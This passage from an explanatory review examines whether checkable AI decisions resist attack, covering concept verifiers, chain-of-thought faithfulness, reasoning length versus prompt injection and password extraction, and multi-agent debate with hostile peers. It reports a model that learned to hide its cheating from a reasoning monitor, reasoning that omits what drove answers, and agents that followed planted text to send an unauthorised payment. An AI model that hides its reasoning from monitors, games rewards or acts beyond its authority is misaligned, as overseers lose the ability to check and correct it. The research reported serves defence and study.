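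The second result is hard to interpret as a failure, because a model that decides from a bird's visible features may have good reason to change its answer when several of those features change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that their generated pictures do not replace standard tests that alter pixels. Neither model had a consistent advantage against random changes, as opposed to optimised attacks, and adding more concepts did not steadily help.

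Developers can train the second part so that a larger change in the concept scores is needed to alter the class, but this may reduce accuracy. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) reports raising the required change from 0.46 to more than 4,200 with a 2.2% loss of accuracy, but its detailed results show accuracy falling from 72.2% to 61.6% at that setting. This is weak evidence either way, because it comes from one researcher and covers only 15 bird species.

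Named concepts have one security advantage over evidence that a model learns without concept labels. Prototype networks classify a picture by comparing it with prototypes, typical examples learned in training, which an attacker can manipulate. *Birds look like cars* (2025) argues that this manipulation doesn't work on concept bottleneck models, because training ties each concept to a label. People could also find a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in the model, more easily by comparing the labelled concepts with the image.

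### Adding an adversary to the concepts

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs. An existing model turns an image into concept scores. Merlin and Morgana then each select a few concepts instead of pixels, and the verifier decides from the selected concepts. For photographs, each prover could select 32 concepts from a vocabulary based on image captions.

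This made the game work on much more complicated images. The table compares the completeness of this version with that of a version that selects pixels, and with the accuracy of a simple concept bottleneck model.

| Image collection | Concept verifier | Pixel version | Simple concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.3% | 15.3% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet | 67.0% | 35.1% | 68.6% |
| COCOLogic | 75.4% | 42.6% | 58.8% |

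The concept verifier's soundness was at least 97.9% on all three. The pixel version also scored above 96%, even though it was right on fewer than half of the images. This is possible because soundness counts "don't know" as a success.

Turan and colleagues also tested whether the game discourages shortcuts, such as recognising a class by grey cubes that happen to accompany it in training. When 5% of the training images in one collection lacked the shortcut, the concept verifier got 98.9% right on images without it, compared with 96.1% for a concept model with a similarly flexible second part. When every training image contained the shortcut, the concept verifier scored 94.2% and the other model 95.0%. Morgana can't expose a false clue that never occurs with the wrong class.

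The information guarantee is harder to verify at this scale. Turan and colleagues treat the theory as motivation and do not measure precision, because continuous concept scores rarely repeat exactly across photographs. Their main experiments also use unaltered images. An attacker who made the first model output the wrong concepts would mislead both Merlin and the verifier, and Morgana's training does not protect against that.

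### Models that see more like people

A model might also be harder to attack if it processed images more like people do. People still see a panda in the altered photograph, so a model that used the same features might label it correctly.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* by attacking 118 vision models with a standard set of strong attacks. They compared the models' accuracy under attack with their scores on 106 benchmarks. Each benchmark measures similarity to primate brain activity, similarity to human behaviour, or performance on engineering tasks such as recognising distorted images.

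Average similarity to brain activity explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness between models. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and was not a statistically significant predictor under stronger ones. The engineering tasks explained up to 27%. A few individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, especially those measuring how models respond to texture or whether they recognise objects by shape. These correlations among existing models don't show that training a model to favour shape would protect it.

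Human-like vision is also different from checkability. A model could process a receipt much as a person does and return only "approved", which gives the clerk nothing to check. Another model could recognise concepts from patterns no person would use, yet list them accurately so that the clerk can verify each one. The study by Hoak and colleagues therefore provides evidence about human-like vision but little about whether checkable decisions resist attack.

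### Does the chain of thought reflect what drives the answer?

Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which is much easier to check than pixels. But a model that answers after its chain of thought still has the original question as input, whereas Arthur receives only what Merlin sends. The model can therefore write an argument about the travel policy and base its answer on something else in the claim.

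In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought shows what determined its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Training on harder problems with a reward for correct answers at first increased how often the hint was mentioned, but the increase soon levelled off.

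The hints resemble an input attack, since text added to the question changed the answer while the written reasoning usually gave other grounds. A clerk who checked every step of that reasoning could miss the hint. Mentioning the hint would not make a model resistant to it, but would give the clerk a chance to notice it.

The rate depends heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues gave models no hints. They asked, for example, whether one place is further south than another, then swapped the places and asked again. A model that argues for "yes" both times has probably fitted at least one argument to an answer it already favoured. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04% when it reasoned at length. The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable, because the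 Anthropic researchers counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer.

Models may be less able to hide the basis for a decision when a task is too hard to solve without writing out the steps. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made hints harder to use, so that a model had to work through them in its reasoning, and the hints' influence became much easier to detect. The decision then depends more on the written reasoning. A model can follow a planted instruction to approve a claim without working through any steps, so this offers little protection against simple attacks.

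These studies used models from 2025 or earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

Using checks of a model's reasoning to train it can weaken the connection between the reasoning and the answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to do so. When they penalised it for reasoning that a monitoring model flagged, it learned to keep cheating without writing down the plan. Using a human checker's verdicts on the reasoning as the reward could have the same effect.

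## Does visible reasoning help a running model resist attack?

A company can use a model's written reasoning as a safeguard without training the model on it. For example, the expense model could write out its reasons for each claim, and a clerk could read them before paying. This makes three separate changes: the model reasons for longer before it answers, someone else can see the reasoning, and someone checks it and can reject the decision.

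An experiment directly tests whether checkable decisions resist attack only if it includes a checker. A model might become harder to fool just because it does more computation, even if nobody reads its reasoning. Visible reasoning that nobody checks may help only the attacker.

### Longer reasoning

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the effect of longer reasoning by itself in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that write a chain of thought before answering, and varied how much the models reasoned by requesting more or less effort. More effort also improves ordinary performance. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and, except in tests with images, did not prompt the models to use the extra reasoning for defence.

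In the main tests, each prompt contained a mathematics problem and a marked block of text that the model was told to ignore. The attacker controlled the block and wanted the model to answer 42, to add 1 to the right answer, or to multiply the right answer by 7. Some attacks filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second model had up to 25 attempts at an attack and learned from each failure.

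For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In one transcript, the model considered answering 42, noticed that the instruction to do so was inside the block it had to ignore, and worked out that 66 × 53 is 3,498. When the attacker wanted the answer multiplied by 7, attack success first rose and then fell as reasoning increased. The researchers think a model with very little reasoning could not follow the attacker's pattern. Longer reasoning also brought attack success to zero in most tests where a web page contained planted instructions.

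Extra reasoning did not help when the rules were ambiguous. An attacking model could rephrase a forbidden request as an innocent one, and it usually got useful information within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the scoring and the model's policy, since an answer to a legitimate question can also help someone with bad intentions. The expense model would have the same difficulty if the travel policy allowed any "reasonable" dinner, because however long it reasoned about an inflated bill, it would have no rule to settle the matter.

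Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much effort it was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five effort levels, then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
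| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |

Attackers had to do roughly twice as much work at the highest level as at the lowest, about the same increase that adversarial training produced for Redwood's injury classifier. With only 20 successes per level, the differences between the middle levels could easily be due to chance.

Attackers can also target the reasoning process. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though o1-preview was much more resistant. At all but the lowest effort setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

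### Steps or computation

Zaremba and colleagues scored the models' final answers, and nobody checked the reasoning. Their results are therefore evidence that extra computation protects a model, but not that checkability does. A supporter of checkable decisions could reply that the models did the extra computation in written steps, which may have helped them check their own work.

In one experiment in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) added computation without adding reasoning steps. They asked models for one-word answers about objects in pictures. An attacker with full access to each model altered the pictures to produce a chosen wrong answer. As a defence, the prompt included a written description of the object and an instruction to trust it over the picture. They repeated the description up to five times, which gave the model more text to process, but the model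 still wrote no reasoning.

Against a model with extensive adversarial training, a successful attack took an average of 25 steps with no description, 51 with one and 63 with five. Against a model without that training, the average rose only from 6 to 7. Most of the improvement came from the first description, which told the model the right answer. Repetition added little compared with the variation between tests. Still, the adversarially trained model became more resistant without producing any steps a person could check.

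McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps most when training has already prepared a model for similar attacks. They tested this with 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Bard, Google's chatbot. Zaremba and colleagues had used the same photographs on a version of o1 that accepts images, and the most reasoning they tried lowered attack success only from 46% to 39%. The table shows how often the models McDonald and colleagues tested classified the photographs correctly.

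| Model | Adversarial training | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two largest models had to choose from 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their scores can't be compared with the others. Only the two adversarially trained models showed statistically significant improvement. The difference between gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points is small, but the overall pattern suggests that longer reasoning adds to adversarial training and does not replace it.

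In one experiment, a reasoning model without adversarial training was given an altered photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The model wrote that the snout was absent and misidentified the insect. After adversarial training of the part that processes images, the same model mentioned the snout 28 times. The experiment did not include a human checker, but a person comparing the original model's reasoning with the photograph could probably have caught the false statement, because alterations of this kind rarely hide an object from people.

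### Newer models

Results for more recent models are less encouraging than those for o1. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra against an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. On one set of AI agent tasks, the attacker's first attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. The researchers did not retrain the attacker for each effort level, so an attacker trained against high effort might have done better there.

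Longer reasoning can help the attacker. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), turning on the reasoning mode of Alibaba's Qwen-Flash raised attack success in seven of eight comparisons. In simulated banking tasks, one attack's success rate rose from 33% to 66%. The researchers suggest that reasoning made the model better at carrying out planted instructions but not at detecting them. Attacks on o1 also succeeded more often at first as reasoning increased, but further reasoning eventually defeated them.

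Greater general ability does not reliably protect a model either. In *INFUSE* (2026), planted instructions compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of attempts but the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

The mathematics tests may have been unusually favourable to reasoning, because the prompt marked exactly which text to ignore. An agent that handles real email or invoices often has to decide for itself which sentences are instructions from its user and which come from someone else, and more reasoning helps only if the model can tell them apart.

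### When an attacker can read the reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues assumed that attackers could not see the models' reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, examined what happens without that assumption. They tested 12 openly available reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. To control how long the models reasoned, they cut the reasoning off at a set number of tokens or added the word "Wait" to make the model continue.

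They scored the final answers and the reasoning separately. The table shows how the share of attacks resisted changed as the token limit rose, in most cases from 100 to 16,000. The two columns give examples from different models.

| Benchmark and attack | Final answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SEP: an instruction planted in a document | QwQ-32B rose from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% |
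| TensorTrust: an attempt to extract a secret password | QwQ-32B rose from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B fell by roughly 60% |
| SORRY-Bench: a request for harmful content | Qwen3-8B stayed at about 70% | Models fell by 20% to 40% |

The second column assumes that an attacker can read all the reasoning but cannot change it. Wu and colleagues did not let attackers use what they read to design better attacks. They counted the reasoning as a failure if it contained the forbidden content, regardless of the final answer. In one test, the model had to explain a law, and a planted question asked what books are made of. A model that wrote "paper" in its reasoning but explained only the law would fail on its reasoning even though its final answer passed.

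Longer text gives forbidden content more chances to appear. If each token has a probability of at least p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of L tokens is harmful is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This explains why longer reasoning fails the test more often, but it does not mean an attacker can control the model's decisions more easily.

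Wu and colleagues caution that the practical risk depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change the final output, so the steepest fall in the table may matter least. But a password is compromised as soon as it appears in reasoning that the attacker can read. Reasoning about a harmful request may also contain dangerous details, even if the model then refuses to answer.

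An attacker could also learn from the reasoning. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports that attacks written in the target model's reasoning style succeeded up to 50% of the time on tasks where similar standard attacks never worked. Visible reasoning would presumably make that style easier to copy.

### Showing the steps only to a checker

One reply is that the clerk sees the reasoning, while the employee who submits the claim sees only the decision. A password in the reasoning would then stay inside the company, and an attacker would have less to study.

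Hiding the reasoning does not help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated the use of outside tools during models' reasoning and planted instructions to misuse the tools. One model, Phi-4-reasoning, resisted every attack with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% with 8,000. If the expense model could send money while reasoning, a clerk would have to approve each payment before it went through, because reading the reasoning afterwards would be too late. The researchers call their simulation a proof of concept.

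Determined outsiders may also get a model to reveal its reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants made both o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

The attacker's text can still reach the checker if the reasoning quotes it. A retouched receipt might include a false note saying a manager has already approved the claim, and the model might repeat this as fact. The clerk checking the reasoning needs access to the original records to find out that the note is false.

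Reading the reasoning also takes time. In ordinary English, 16,000 tokens is about 12,000 words, which would take a clerk an hour to read at 200 words a minute. Some models resisted attack best when their reasoning was longest, but the longest reasoning is also the hardest for a person to check. The clerk could ask for a summary, but it might leave out the sentence that reveals the attack.

If the company keeps the reasoning secret, an employee whose claim it refuses cannot check the decision, and neither can an outside auditor without special access. Both have to trust the company's clerk. The company could publish a rewritten explanation, but that might not describe what determined the decision.

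A company could avoid part of this conflict by publishing the evidence for a decision and keeping the rest of the reasoning private. To check the taxi fare, the employee needs only the receipt, the amount and the relevant rule. This works when the published evidence settles the question, as it does in an interactive proof. To check a judgement, such as whether a dinner was reasonable, the employee might need to see much more of the reasoning.

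### Discussion before an answer

Other models could do some of the checking. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers before the system gives a final answer. Unlike debate as a training method, this happens while the system is in use, and the models normally work together to find the right answer.

An early experiment found that discussion with a safety-trained model could make a compromised model's replies less offensive. Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, gave models prompts that people had written to elicit offensive or dangerous replies. A program scored each reply by the probability that it was offensive. A version of Llama 2 without safety training, prompted to give harmful answers, scored 0.62. Two rounds of discussion with a safety-trained version reduced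 this to 0.43, whereas two rounds of reviewing its own answer reduced it only to 0.53. However, the discussion also raised the safety-trained version's score from 0.28 to 0.36.

A participant that deliberately argues for a wrong answer can do more damage. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, put one such model in a group of three that decided by majority vote. The group's accuracy usually fell by 10 to almost 40 percentage points. Adding participants or rounds helped little. GPT-4o was the most resistant of the five models tested.

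Using different models can make a group less likely to share a mistake. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) started with three copies of Llama-3.1-70B working on hard mathematics problems. They then replaced one copy with gpt-oss-120b, which either tried to answer correctly or argued for a wrong answer.

| Third participant | Changes of answer that ended up wrong, after the first exchange | Final accuracy of honest participants |
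|---|---|---|
| Another copy of Llama | 89% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 35% | 71% |
| Hostile gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 22% |

Whether to add the new model depends on how likely it is to be hostile. Using the rate of harmful changes, Nilayam and colleagues calculate a break-even probability of about 98%. By that measure, adding the model is worthwhile unless it is almost certainly hostile, but the rate was already so high that a hostile model could hardly raise it. The same calculation with final accuracy gives about 59%, because a hostile model lowers accuracy by 20 points and an honest one raises it by 29.

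An honest outsider also helped when the group already contained a hostile copy of Llama. On problems that all the honest participants had initially answered correctly, at least one of them later switched to a wrong answer 31% of the time. Replacing an honest Llama with gpt-oss-120b reduced this to 6%. The new model counts as one of the honest participants, so some of the improvement may come from its own ability rather than from protecting the remaining Llama. With GPT-4.1 as the original model, the rate fell only from 9.1% to 5.4%.

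### Wrong answers and unauthorised actions

Discussion may protect answers better than it protects actions. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of attack on a single GPT-4o agent and on a group of five, whose final decision came from a separate coordinating model.

For one factual question in a test, false documents named Clarke as the answer when the correct answer was Clauser. Three of the five agents received the false documents and kept giving the wrong answer, but the coordinator compared the evidence and chose Clauser. Across the questions in this test, attacks aimed at a wrong answer succeeded 74% as often against the group as against the single agent. This somewhat supports checking evidence before a decision, but two agents still had access to correct documents.

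The result was worse in another test, where every agent saw the same planted text. The user had asked only for a change of address, but a shared file directed the agents to a second file containing an instruction to make a payment. The single agent read the second file but changed only the address. In the group, two of the five agents initially recommended paying. After discussion, all five recommended it, and the coordinator sent $98.70.

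On office tasks with planted text, the group took unauthorised actions between 1.2 and 3 times as often as the single agent, depending on the attacker's goal. The researchers counted any unauthorised action, even if the attacker hadn't requested it. In one case, the coordinator saved its answer to a file without permission. So some of the increase may reflect a larger system doing unnecessary things, but that doesn't explain the payment.

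Studies disagree about whether groups of agents resist jailbreaks better than single agents do. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that their jailbreaks succeeded slightly less often against a group of agents than against one. Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Amplified Vulnerabilities*, found debate systems more vulnerable than single models, and an attack designed for debate made the difference much larger. Their result is a better guide to how such systems would fare against an adaptive attacker.

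More capable models resisted hostile participants better. When three of five GPT-4o agents worked together to promote a wrong answer, they changed the group's answer on 28.3% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. The rate under the same attack was 6.9% for GPT-5 and 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra. But these figures apply only when the coordinator is honest. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues compromised the coordinator in a GPT-4o system, the attack succeeded every time, because the coordinator could ignore the other agents' conclusions.
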